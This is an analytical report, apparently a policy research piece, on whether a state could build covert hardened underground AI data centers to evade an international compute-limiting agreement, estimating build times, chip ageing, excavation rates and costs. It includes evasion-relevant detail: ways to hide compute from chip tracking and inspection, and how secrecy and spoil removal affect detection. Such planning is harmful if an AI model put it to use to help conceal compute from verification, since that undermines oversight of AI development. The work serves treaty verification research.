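# Build time of hardened underground sites and the ageing of AI chips: does hidden underground AI compute make sense?

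## The argument that underground AI sites would be out of date before they open

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, are chips designed to train and run AI models. The largest AI systems need tens of thousands of them working together, so their data centers are large industrial sites that need a lot of power. Most proposals for an international agreement to limit AI would take advantage of this scale by counting accelerators and monitoring their use. A state that meant to break such an agreement would need accelerators that the other parties did not know about, and it might put them in a tunnel, an old mine or a bunker.

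One objection to underground AI sites is that their chips could be far out of date by the time the sites open. Digging a large hall out of rock can take years, while chipmakers release a better accelerator every year or two. The objection is reasonable, but it rests on several assumptions that are easy to miss.

### Why an agreement has to know where the chips are

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, gives three reasons for checking compute (computing power). Frontier AI needs a great deal of it, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. This compute sits in large clusters, which outsiders can monitor. Governments can restrict it, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. The supply chain also makes checking easier. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one company,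 TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three firms make the fast memory that goes with them.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement has to be under control. They divide the work into three jobs:

- keeping the chips in monitored facilities from breaking the rules
- making sure that newly made chips go into monitored facilities
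- finding existing chips that nobody has declared

They think a determined coalition could do the first two today, if necessary by switching facilities off or halting chip production. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as violations require less compute, because a small facility looks much like any other building.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have governments require owners to report every cluster of more than 16 H100s. Large data centers could stay where they are, under monitoring, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely.

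An undeclared site undoes much of this because most of the checking tools work only at a known address. Inspectors need a building to visit, and somebody has to install the cameras, the power meters and the devices that record what a chip is doing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore separate verifying that declared computing follows the rules from verifying that there is no undeclared computing, which includes showing that no party has a hidden data center. Even complete success at the first task would not accomplish the second. Baker and colleagues also note that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust others to do the same, so the possibility of a hidden site could make an agreement fail even if nobody ever built one. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a draft treaty article with commentary, lists gaining confidence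 that no party is running a secret project on undeclared chips as a "significant challenge".

Arms control negotiators faced a similar problem with underground nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls the 1963 talks on a complete test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests. The parallel is limited because a nuclear test is over in a moment, while a data center has to draw power for months. Daley regards a large training run as a fairly visible industrial event, and treats the secret cluster as one of several problems, alongside training runs spread over many firms or countries.

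Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings. They think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 accelerators if it already had them. That condition matters for an underground project, which needs chips as well as a hall. The number of chips that could escape tracking is disputed, but *Introducing Plan A*, a summary of one proposed US–China deal, cites an estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

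### The argument, step by step

A hardened site is one built to survive attack, here by being placed under rock or under thick concrete and earth. A covert site is one that a party to an agreement has not declared and tries to keep unknown. A site can be either without being the other. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is considering hardening a publicly known AI project. After Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the country and a third in Bahrain, officials began to rethink the project, a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The options include using blast-resistant concrete, building some of the data centers underground, and putting those with the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42, the firm that leads the project, says work is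 going ahead as planned.

The case against a site that is both hardened and covert goes like this:

1. Building a hardened site takes years.
2. A new generation of accelerators appears every one to two years.
3. So the site opens with outdated chips, or it opens too late to matter.

The last step contains an "or" because the outcome depends on when the state buys its chips. Suppose construction takes four years. If the state buys the chips when digging starts, they will be two to four generations behind when it switches them on. If it buys them at the end, they will be current, but the site will have done no computing for four years, and a rival may already have built what the project was meant to build first.

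Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) make a similar argument about seabed data centers in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* They put the interval between chip generations at 12 to 18 months. Operators seal servers into underwater pods for three to five years and cannot upgrade them during that time, so the hardware falls two to five generations behind before anyone opens the pod. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the company formally dropped the project in 2024. Teague and colleagues report that observers widely blame the difficulty of servicing, upgrading and replacing sealed hardware. The comparison is imperfect because hardware in a pod becomes outdated while it is in use, whereas the argument about underground sites concerns the time before they open.

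Each step of the argument needs something that the list above leaves out.

The first step depends on when the state buys its chips. Slow digging does not age chips that the state has not yet ordered, and a state that already owns accelerators could run them in an ordinary building until the hall is ready. But the state may not be able to delay its purchase. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored facility. If they do this well, no new chips reach hidden sites after the agreement begins, so a state that expected this would have to buy early, however long construction took. The first step also assumes that the state has to dig the site out of solid rock, but it might already own a mine or a bunker.

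The second step assumes that rivals keep growing. An H100 keeps its speed when Nvidia launches a better chip. It becomes outdated compared with what other people are running, and an agreement might hold them back. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, puts the growth in computing power per dollar of hardware at 37% a year at today's pace and borrows an assumption of 6% a year for a regime like MIRI's.

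Whether a hidden site would open too late to matter depends on what the government building it wants. Old chips are a serious handicap if the aim is to stay ahead of everyone else. But if the aim is to train a system of some fixed capability that the agreement forbids, time may even help, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later.

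The third step assumes that the space will only ever hold one set of chips. If a crew can replace the accelerators, the chips present on opening day are only the first of several sets, and it makes little sense to judge the whole excavation by them. Teague and colleagues think that hardware would be much easier to maintain underground than underwater, which is some reason to expect that people could replace it too. But newer chips may not suit an older hall. Parshall notes that the most efficient designs need liquid cooling, which uses specialized equipment in place of ordinary air conditioning. A hall laid out for air-cooled H100s might need extensive rebuilding, which the crew would have to do in secret.

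These assumptions also affect one another. An agreement strict enough to stop a state from buying chips late would probably also slow its rivals, so the hidden chips would be older but their age would be less of a handicap.

### From megawatts to chips

Engineers measure a data center's size by its power, but agreements are written in terms of chips, so estimating what an underground site could do requires converting between the two. Power here means the IT load, which is the electricity the computers draw, in megawatts, excluding cooling and other overhead. Chips are counted in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, which Parshall, following MIRI's draft, sets at 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. This unit allows different kinds of chips to be added together, but it measures only arithmetic speed and leaves out memory and the connections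 between chips, which also affect how well a cluster can train a large model. MIRI's draft sets a separate memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes per cluster.

Scher and Thiergart give a power draw of about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kilowatts each. The chip itself draws 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest goes to the server around it, including ordinary processors, memory, fans and power conversion. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, or almost the same per chip.

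The worked calculations from here on use one imaginary site, called the 100 MW example. It is an underground data center with an IT load of 100 megawatts, and it holds about 77,000 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each.

Other methods of counting give different totals. Teague and colleagues include the network switches that connect the servers and estimate roughly 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, so the 100 megawatts in the example would power about 67,000. Parshall observes that servers running real jobs draw about 80% of their rated power, or around 1 kilowatt per H100, so the same 100 megawatts could run 100,000. A cautious builder would still size the electrical supply for the rated power, which is a reason to keep the estimate of 77,000.

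The choice of chip makes a bigger difference, and Parshall's figures for two servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, show how much bigger.

| What fills the site | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents in 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers with network switches (Teague and colleagues) | 1.5 | 67,000 |
| H100 servers at rated power (Scher and Thiergart) | 1.3 | 77,000 |
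| H100 servers at typical working load (Parshall) | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| Air-cooled B200 servers at rated power (Parshall) | 0.79 | 126,000 |
| Liquid-cooled GB200 servers at rated power (Parshall) | 0.66 | 152,000 |

The same hall and power supply can do about twice as much work with liquid-cooled GB200 servers as with H100s. Scher and Thiergart put the general trend in computing power per watt at about 1.6 times a year. If that held, a state that filled the hall two years later would get about 2.6 times the computing power from the same 100 megawatts. The argument about outdated chips leaves out this benefit of delay and includes only the drawback.

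Parshall puts the extra power needed for cooling at 30% to 110% of what the computers draw, with 60% as his working figure, so the 100 MW example might need about 160 MW in all. A well-designed site could need less.

Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s, running continuously, could complete a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in two years. The 77,000 in the example would need a little over six months if the work divided perfectly among them. The example site is modest by commercial standards, at about a tenth of the 1-gigawatt first phase of the Emirati campus. It is also roughly ten times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably find a data center above ground.

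## How long it takes to build a hardened underground data center

A new 100-megawatt data center in solid rock would probably take three and a half to five years from the first blast to the first computing. A typical American data center of the same size takes about two years on the surface, so building in rock adds roughly one and a half to three years. These rough estimates rest on published digging rates and a handful of past projects, and they depend heavily on how tightly the builder packs the computers.

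### The order of the work

Engineers first have to investigate the rock by drilling boreholes, digging small exploratory tunnels and measuring the stress in the ground. *Excavation of a 69-m diameter and 94-m high cavern* (Asaoka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) describes this work at Hyper-Kamiokande, a neutrino detector under 600 meters of rock in Japan. The project started in February 2020, and crews began the access tunnels 15 months later, in May 2021. During those months they drilled 725 meters of boreholes and dug 96 meters of sampling tunnels. They had a head start because they could reach the rock from the tunnels of an existing mine. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, allowed more than a year for the first phase of ground investigation for a proposed 91-kilometer collider, according to *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (Benedikt, Zimmermann and colleagues,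 2025).

Digging can start before the design is final. At Hyper-Kamiokande, engineers kept measuring how the rock moved during the dig and changed the supports in response.

Crews dig the access tunnels next, because they cannot start on a hall until a tunnel reaches it. At Hyper-Kamiokande, crews started the main hall 18 months after they started the access tunnels, though they dug some side rooms in that time. A vertical shaft is not necessarily quicker. *ILC Reference Design Report Volume 3* (2007), a plan for another large collider, allows one year to dig one.

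In hard rock, crews usually drill holes in the face (the wall of rock at the end of the tunnel), load them, set off the explosives and truck out the debris. Then they knock down loose pieces, spray the new surface with concrete and pin it with steel bolts before starting again. Each round at Hyper-Kamiokande moved the face forward by 3 to 4 meters. Crews therefore have to support the rock as they dig, although in a wide hall one crew can secure the outer wall while another blasts the middle.

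Some finishing work can't start in a stretch of tunnel until after the last blast there. When crews broke through at the Fåberg road tunnel in Norway, they still had to build ditches and a road and protect the tunnel against water and frost before they could start installing equipment, Tunnels & Tunnelling reported.

Fit-out, the installation of power, cooling, cabling and racks, can begin in one data center hall while crews are still digging the next. CERN's planners rearranged their collider schedule to allow this overlap. In the technical infrastructure volume of the *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report*, excavation crews hand over the tunnel in many small sections, and installers start on each one as it becomes free. A data center could do the same only if the builders kept dust and vibration away from the finished halls. *An Energy Recovery Linac for the LHeC* (2022) describes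 how contractors at CERN replaced the diesel engines of their excavators with electric motors so that vibration would not disturb a nearby particle beam.

Installing power and cooling equipment in a tunnel takes less time than digging it. The International Linear Collider (ILC) plan allows four weeks per kilometer for cable trays and pipe supports, three for cooling pipes, three for cables and four for transformers and switchgear, based on experience at existing facilities. If crews worked one after another, each kilometer would take 14 weeks. A hall full of AI servers needs much more power and cooling in the same space than an accelerator tunnel, so installation would probably take longer.

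Work on the power supply can overlap with almost all the other construction. The builder can order generators and transformers, or apply for a grid connection, before the first blast. The work outside then continues while crews dig.

Chips typically arrive at the end of a data center's construction, because they are its most expensive part and earn nothing while idle, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. An underground builder who could still buy chips late would also wait. The site must then be tested and brought to full power. CERN's schedule sets aside six months for final tests of the collider, and *The Compute Coalition* assumes that a 100-megawatt data center takes a further year to go from first operation to full power.

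The opening date therefore depends on how long it takes to survey the site, dig the access tunnel and the first hall, fit out that hall, install the chips and run tests, in that order. Crews can build the other halls and the power supply at the same time, and this work delays the opening only if it falls behind.

### How fast crews can remove the rock

A simple formula gives the digging time in days:

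time = volume ÷ (tunnel cross-section × daily advance × number of working faces)

The volume is in cubic meters, the cross-section in square meters and the advance in meters per day. A face is a place where a crew can dig, so a tunnel that crews dig from both ends has two faces.

The Fåberg tunnel gives a realistic cross-section for an underground hall. Crews removed over 450,000 cubic meters of rock from its two parallel tubes, each 2.8 kilometers long, so each tube has a cross-section of about 80 square meters. A hall with that cross-section could be 16 meters wide and 5 meters high.

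tunnelbuilder's *Excavation of the northern tube of the Bjonnas twin tube tunnel* reports an advance of 5 to 7 meters a day per tube for another Norwegian road tunnel, depending on how often crews had to stop and inject the ground with sealant. Crews dug the tube from both ends, so each face advanced 2.5 to 3.5 meters a day if both crews worked the whole time, or the full 5 to 7 if they took turns. The slow case below uses 2.5 meters a day and the fast case uses 7.

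Tunnel boring machines, which grind through rock with a rotating head, look much faster on paper. The LHeC study expects them to advance two to four times as fast as conventional methods in good, uniform ground. But their speed varies a lot:

- about 5 meters a day per machine on CERN's LEP tunnel in the 1980s, 20 as a typical figure and 40 in favorable Texas rock, according to *Exploration of a High Luminosity 100 TeV Proton Antiproton Collider* (2017)
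- 16 meters a day in CERN's current plans, falling to 9 in difficult limestone
- 752 meters in July 2025, or 24 a day, for a water tunnel whose machine came from Terratec, which supplied the figure to Tunnels & Tunnelling

These machines also cut narrow tunnels. One that bores a 4-meter-wide tunnel at 20 meters a day removes about 250 cubic meters of rock daily, while a drill-and-blast crew on an 80-square-meter face removes 200 to 560. Setting up the machine takes three months in the ILC plan and four to six in CERN's. *A New Nuclear Reactor Neutrino Experiment to Measure theta 13* recommends considering drill and blast, or a smaller cutting machine called a roadheader, for layouts that are short, wide or complicated. A group of computer halls is short, wide and complicated, so the calculation assumes drill and blast.

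The volume is the hardest number to estimate. Bynet, an Israeli company, runs a purpose-built data center nine stories below a technology park in Jerusalem. AI Magazine's *Bynet Data Centres* lists its size as 14,000 square meters, 1,650 racks and 8 megawatts. If each floor is 5 meters high, the volume is 70,000 cubic meters, or 8,750 per megawatt. A 100-megawatt site built the same way would need 875,000 cubic meters.

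That is almost certainly too much for an AI site, because the Jerusalem racks draw under 5 kilowatts each, while a rack with four of the H100 servers described earlier would draw about 41 kilowatts. The 100 MW example would need about 2,450 of these racks, which would fit in 21,000 square meters at Jerusalem's floor space per rack. The space needed for transformers, pumps and cooling equipment grows with power, not with the number of racks, so it seems prudent to double that area, which gives a volume of roughly 200,000 cubic meters.

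A second Israeli project falls in between. *Techtonic to build one of Israel's largest, most secure data centers* (Israel Defense, 2023) describes a planned underground center with a 16-megawatt supply and 15,000 square meters of floor space. Scaled up to 100 megawatts, with the same 5-meter floor height, it would need about 470,000 cubic meters of space.

Builders have dug halls on this scale before. Asaoka and colleagues list a hydropower cavern of 250,000 cubic meters in Japan and one of about 1.3 million at Baihetan in China.

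The table gives the months of digging for each volume. Crews dig at two faces in the slow case and four in the fast case. The last two rows use the average pace of real projects, which is explained below.

| Pace of digging | Rock removed per day | 200,000 m³ | 470,000 m³ | 875,000 m³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast case | 2,240 m³ | 3 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| Slow case | 400 m³ | 16 months | 39 months | 72 months |
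| Cheyenne Mountain | 460 m³ | 14 months | 33 months | 62 months |
| Hyper-Kamiokande | 310 m³ | 21 months | 50 months | 93 months |

Both real projects are close to the slow case and far from the fast one. Road-tunnel crews repeat the same round of drilling and blasting thousands of times on a standard face, whereas crews in a large hall have to work around each other and support a wide roof. *The Compact Linear Collider (CLIC)* (2019), another CERN plan, uses a rate of 300 cubic meters a day for caverns, almost exactly what Hyper-Kamiokande achieved. The fast case is best read as a limit that a very well-organized project might approach in good rock.

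### What past projects took

Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, the best-known hardened site in the United States, was the command center of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defense organization. *The storied history of Cheyenne Mountain* (Laslie, 2020) dates the first planning to January 1956 and the groundbreaking to June 1961. NORAD declared the center operational on April 20, 1966, four years and ten months after the groundbreaking. The U.S. Space Force's *Cheyenne Mountain Space Force Station* gives February 6, 1967, as the date of full operation.

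Miners finished most of the digging in only 367 days, according to Chavana's *Airmen operate America's fortress*. They removed more than 6 million cubic feet of granite, or about 170,000 cubic meters, according to CSPM's *NORAD*, a page from a Colorado Springs museum. Dividing that volume by 367 days gives the 460 cubic meters a day in the table. The volume is also close to that of the compact version of the 100 MW example.

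But Laslie explains that the excavation was not complete until May 1964. A fault ran through the ceiling at one tunnel intersection, and builders had to support the ceiling with a massive concrete dome. The dig should have taken a year but took almost three, though work on the interior buildings went ahead during the repairs. The center opened two years later. Part of that time went into 1960s command computers that had no off-the-shelf equivalent, so a modern data center might finish this stage faster.

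Hyper-Kamiokande is a more recent example of how long excavation alone can take. Crews removed 479,000 cubic meters of rock between May 2021 and July 2025, including rock from access tunnels and side rooms. This took 50 months even with modern equipment, two shifts and rock that was very good by Japanese standards. The main hall is unusually wide and tall, so the work was slower than digging a row of ordinary halls would be.

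Fordow, Iran's uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, is a closer comparison because Iran kept it secret at first. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency that construction began in the second half of 2007, and enrichment started there around the end of 2011. The project took a little over four years, or longer if work began before the date Iran gave.

The Jerusalem center is less useful for estimating total build time because its start date is not public. In *There's data in them hills*, Shachar (2020) describes visiting the four-floor bunker in August 2020, when it was a few weeks from operation. Oracle opened its cloud center in October 2021, and The Algemeiner's *Oracle Opens First of Two Cloud Data Centers in Israel* (2021) places it nine floors underground in a Jerusalem technology park, which matches Bynet's site. If they are the same place, a major tenant opened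 14 months after the bunker was nearly ready, though other customers may have moved in sooner.

Techtonic's plan is the most optimistic of these examples. In February 2023, before it had a full construction permit, the company expected to finish by the second quarter of 2025, a little over two years later. This was a developer's forecast for a site with less than a sixth of the power of the 100 MW example, but it suggests that a smaller underground center need not take much longer to build than a surface one, at least if it does not go deep into a mountain.

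The two completed sites with known start and opening dates took between four and five years to build. Neither was a data center, but both needed a hall in rock, a power supply and a lot of delicate equipment.

### How much longer than on the surface

Build times for underground and surface sites should be measured from the same starting point. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count from the announcement of a data center, or from the start of construction, until its first chips run. They leave out earlier planning and land permits. They estimate 24 months for a large operator in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The Emirati figure does not allow for delays from the war with Iran.

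These figures are judgments rather than simple averages. For the United States, the paper uses about 20 projects from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. Those with on-site power took 13 months on average, and those on the grid took 25. The paper raises these averages to 18 and 30 months, partly because the database may overrepresent unusually fast projects and partly because queues for grid connections have grown. The 24-month figure is the midpoint of the two adjusted numbers. The paper gives its figures for other countries with less confidence.

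OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, a fast surface project, had its first 147 megawatts running after 13 months. At the slow end, the company Colt opened a 100-megawatt data center in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

The Carnegie study mainly finds that a data center's returns depend more on how soon it starts running than on electricity prices, taxes or tariffs. Part of the wait is often for power, which is why the American estimate is a year longer for sites on the grid than for those with on-site power. A builder can dig while waiting for electricity, so if the grid connection takes 30 months and the underground hall takes 20, building in rock adds no time.

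To work this out for the 100 MW example, take the compact version with 200,000 cubic meters of halls and add a one-kilometer access tunnel, which has only one face. At 7 meters a day the tunnel takes 5 months, and at 2.5 meters it takes 13. Then allow 12 months for fit-out, chips and tests, which is close to the time Abilene needed for the entire job. The totals are:

- fast: 5 + 3 + 12 = 20 months
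- slow: 13 + 16 + 12 = 41 months

The next table subtracts the surface times from these totals, on the assumption that power takes equally long to arrive above and below ground. A zero means the underground site would be ready before its power arrives.

| Surface site | Months to first operation | Extra months, fast digging | Extra months, slow digging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, first 147 MW | 13 | 7 | 28 |
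| United States, on-site power | 18 | 2 | 23 |
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | 0 | 19 |
| United States, overall | 24 | 0 | 17 |
| United States, grid power | 30 | 0 | 11 |
| Germany | 42 | 0 | 0 |

Real caverns match the slow case, so the best estimate for the United States is that building underground adds about 17 months. A roomier site, with 470,000 cubic meters of halls, would take 64 months in the slow case, 40 more than on the surface. That is close to the 62 months that Hyper-Kamiokande's 50 months of digging plus a year of fit-out would take.

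The calculation leaves out the ground survey, which would add perhaps another year for a builder starting from nothing. The Carnegie figures also omit the planning stage for surface projects, but those projects require much less detailed knowledge of the rock.

The estimate is also based on installers waiting until crews have dug every hall. If they could start when half the space was ready, the slow total would fall from 41 months to about 33. The site would then open at half power, which is a small drawback, since surface data centers also open in phases.

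### Whether a state could go faster

A government in a hurry could excavate the halls faster by putting more crews on more faces and working around the clock. In the slow case, going from two faces to four cuts the total from 41 months to 33, and going to eight saves only another four months. Even with unlimited faces, the project would take 25 months, because the access tunnel and the fit-out would take as long as before. A shorter tunnel would help more, but it usually means less rock overhead and so less protection.

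Excavating at more faces also creates problems, because all the debris has to leave through the same few tunnels that bring in workers, concrete and fresh air. Hyper-Kamiokande's managers saved time another way, by scheduling blasts for the change of shift so that crews did not have to withdraw and wait.

Bad ground is harder to fix with money. At Hyper-Kamiokande, the rock above one of the approach tunnels was worse than expected, and engineers had to rearrange the last part of the dig. The B1M's *Inside the World's Deepest Subsea Tunnel* reports that a recent breach in Norway's Rogfast undersea tunnel let in 5,000 to 6,000 liters of water a minute. In it, Anne-Merete Gilje, who works on the project, says uncertain geology could "destroy the whole project". A careful survey lowers this risk but takes time. A state that skips it to save a year may lose two later, as Cheyenne Mountain did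 with its ceiling.

A state could also avoid rock by digging an open pit, building a thick concrete structure in it and covering it with earth. This should be quicker because many machines can work in a pit at once, but the site would be visible from above until the builders covered it.

Secrecy can shorten or lengthen a build. A government that exempts its project from permits and public consultation can skip stages that delay commercial builders, and it can give itself priority for electrical equipment. Planning and approval for Cheyenne Mountain took over five years before the first blast, and a determined state might need much less time. But a covert project can hire fewer firms, cannot openly recruit specialists and may have to limit how much activity is visible at any one time.

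No good measurement exists of secrecy's net effect on build time. Fordow took about as long to build as Cheyenne Mountain, but the two sites are too different for that to prove much. By the formula, if secrecy forced the builder in the slow case to work on one face instead of two, digging the halls would take 33 months and the total would rise from 41 months to 58.

Building faster also makes a site harder to hide. Outsiders can already follow surface construction by satellite. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study, used commercial images to check official building dates and found inconsistencies. Such images show roads, vehicles and changes in terrain. They don't show underground halls, but the rock dug out of those halls has to be hauled away. The debris from Cheyenne Mountain took up about twice as much space as the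 solid granite. At that ratio, and with 15 cubic meters to a truck, removing the rock would take about 50 truckloads a day for 16 months in the slow case, or about 300 a day for three months in the fast case.

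## What hardened construction costs per megawatt

Building the 100 MW example under rock would probably add between $230 million and $1.25 billion to a project that would cost about $3.8 billion on the surface. The range is wide because tunneling prices depend heavily on the rock and the layout, and because few builders publish what they pay for blast protection. The computers cost the same underground as on the surface, and even at the top of the range they cost more than everything else combined.

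### The price on the surface

*Methodology*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses $38 million per megawatt of IT load to estimate the cost of the large AI data centers in the group's database. Of this, $26 million is for servers and networking, and $12 million is for construction, which includes the land, the building, the power and cooling equipment, and utility works such as substations. The cost is about $30 million per megawatt of total power, which includes cooling. At that rate, one building at Stargate Abilene, which draws 147 megawatts in all, would cost about $4.4 billion.

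When Epoch AI launched the database, it used a higher estimate of $44 million, with $30 million for computers and $14 million for the rest. The computers' share was the same, about two-thirds. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also find that computers make up most of the capital cost, but they start from Epoch AI's figures, so their finding is not independent confirmation.

Construction prices vary between countries much more than chip prices do. VnExpress' *Singapore ranked world's 2nd-most expensive market for data center construction* gives $11.4 million per megawatt for Kuala Lumpur and $6.1 million for Shanghai. A builder in Shanghai might save about $6 million per megawatt compared with Epoch AI's American figure, though the two estimates may not cover exactly the same items. That saving would be larger than the cost of hardening in the low case below.

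Cost benchmarks for surface data centers are of little use in estimating the cost of a tunnel. KPMG's comparison of data center costs, for example, excludes unusual ground conditions. Norway offers better evidence because it has built power stations, water plants and waste stores inside mountains for decades.

### Digging and finishing the halls

The basic formula is:

cost per MW = cubic meters per MW × cost per cubic meter

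The volumes in the previous section come to 2,000 cubic meters per megawatt for a compact AI site, 4,700 for Techtonic's planned center, and 8,750 for the Jerusalem bunker.

An underground hydropower station is a reasonable cost comparison because it is a large hall in rock with an access tunnel and a lot of heavy electrical equipment. NVE's *Cost base for hydropower plants* (2012), a manual from Norway's energy regulator, gives a cost of 2,000 to 2,250 kroner per cubic meter at January 2010 prices. This covers a finished hall, with rock support, concrete, interior work, ventilation and lighting, but not the turbines, the generators or the developer's own expenses.

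Blasting the rock costs only 230 kroner of that, and NVE adds 15% of the blasting cost for rock support. Concrete, with its steel and molds, makes up about two-thirds of the price before overheads. NVE's figure may be too high for a data center, because servers don't need the massive foundations that turbines do.

The prices also need updating. Norconsult's *Price Regulation Hydroelectric Projects* puts Norwegian tunnel and construction prices in January 2026 at about 3.2 times their 1997 level. If they rose at a steady rate, they are now about 1.9 times their 2010 level. At 10 kroner to the dollar, a finished hall now costs roughly $380 to $430 per cubic meter. The low case uses $400. NVE warns that the real cost can exceed its estimate by 70%, so the high case uses $730.

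The budget for a real project falls between these two prices. Between 2004 and 2007, Bergen built a drinking-water plant inside a mountain. The Norwegian Tunnelling Society's *Norwegian Rock Caverns* (2016) lists a budget of 300 million kroner and 120,000 cubic meters of excavated rock, or 2,500 kroner per cubic meter. Updated the same way, that is about $550 to $600 per cubic meter today, including the plant's pumps and filters as well as the space around them.

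| Layout | Cubic meters per MW | Cost per MW at $400 per m³ | Cost per MW at $730 per m³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact AI site | 2,000 | $0.8 million | $1.5 million |
| Techtonic's floor space | 4,700 | $1.9 million | $3.4 million |
| Jerusalem's floor space | 8,750 | $3.5 million | $6.4 million |

The halls of the 100 MW example would therefore cost between $80 million and $640 million.

The access tunnel costs much less. NVE's formula gives about 37,000 kroner per meter for a tunnel with a cross-section of 80 square meters, or about $7 million per kilometer at today's prices. In the earlier schedule, that kilometer takes 5 to 13 months to dig, so the tunnel affects the opening date far more than the budget.

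Large openings are also cheaper per cubic meter than small ones. In decades-old prices that the Norwegian Tunnelling Society (2020) has put online, a tunnel with a 10-square-meter cross-section cost $600 a meter, or $60 per cubic meter of rock, while one with a 70-square-meter cross-section cost $1,200 a meter, or $17 per cubic meter.

### How denser racks shrink the hole

The compact site needs less than a quarter of Jerusalem's space per megawatt because its racks draw over eight times as much power. About half of its 2,000 cubic meters per megawatt holds the racks, and the rest holds power and cooling equipment.

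The move from ordinary servers to AI servers has already brought most of the possible saving, and further increases in density would save less. Racks of 100 kilowatts would need only about 420 cubic meters per megawatt, but the power and cooling equipment would still need 1,000. The total would fall from about 2,000 cubic meters per megawatt to about 1,420, and the cost of the halls from $0.8 million to $0.6 million per megawatt.

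Salivio (2026), in *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design*, reports that an American startup's much more compact underground design could fit 1,000 megawatts of IT load on 30 acres, or about 120 square meters per megawatt. That would be about 600 cubic meters per megawatt with a single 5-meter-high floor, and more with several floors. The company's performance figures are only targets so far.

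### Blast protection, power and cooling

In a deep site, the rock overhead provides most of the protection against bombs, and the entrances are the weak points. Some protection against attacks through the entrances costs almost nothing. According to the Norwegian Tunnelling Society, the engineers of the Global Seed Vault on Svalbard considered a grenade attack and placed the storage halls to the side of the access tunnel, so that a missile fired down the tunnel would not reach them.

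Thick concrete at the entrances adds little to the cost of an AI data center. At NVE's unit prices, reinforced concrete with three times NVE's usual amount of steel costs about $2,000 per cubic meter today. In the low case, a builder would use 10,000 cubic meters, enough to fill 125 meters of a road tunnel, and spend $20 million, or $0.2 million per megawatt.

The high case allows $1 million per megawatt for blast doors, valves that close the air ducts when a shock wave arrives, and spring mounts for the equipment. This figure is a guess and the weakest in the calculation, but tripling it would add only $2 million to a total of about $50 million per megawatt.

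Power and cooling equipment is a larger item. The $12 million for surface construction already includes this equipment, but heat has to travel further to leave a mountain and crews have to work in confined spaces. The low case therefore adds 10% to the surface construction cost, and the high case adds 40%. No published underground AI site provides a better figure. For comparison, Turner & Townsend, a construction consultancy, finds that liquid-cooled data centers cost 7% to 10% more than air-cooled ones in the United States, and VnExpress reports increases of 20% to 40% in capital spending, largely from advanced cooling and bigger electrical systems.

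An underground site saves the cost of an ordinary building. *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, an unsigned online estimate, puts the shell, site and land at $2.5 million to $4 million per megawatt, and electrical equipment at $4 million to $8 million. The calculation here does not subtract the cost of the shell, so it probably overstates the cost of hardening, especially in the low case.

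| Millions of dollars per MW of IT load | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Halls, dug and finished | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Access tunnels (1 km, or 3 km at 30% above NVE's price) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Blast protection and sealed entrances | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Extra cost of power and cooling | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Hardening premium | 2.3 | 12.5 |
| Ordinary construction | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Servers and network | 26.0 | 26.0 |
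| Whole project | 40.3 | 50.5 |

The hardening premium, which is what the builder pays beyond the price of a surface site, is 6% of the project's total cost in the low case and 25% in the high case. The high case combines Norway's upper price with the roomiest layout, which few builders of AI sites would choose. For a compact site at the same high prices, the premium would be about $7.6 million per megawatt, or 17% of the total cost.

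The premium looks smaller still as a yearly cost, because a rock hall lasts much longer than the chips in it. Epoch AI has a separate model of the annual cost of a 1-gigawatt American data center. It multiplies each purchase by the share the owner must recover every year, with interest, which is 24% for servers and 13% for buildings. With electricity, staff and maintenance, the total is $8.5 million per megawatt a year. At the 13% rate for buildings, hardening adds $0.3 million to that in the low case and $1.6 million in the high case, or 4% to 19%. A state that expected to lose the site within a few years would have to spread the cost over fewer years, so the yearly cost would be higher.

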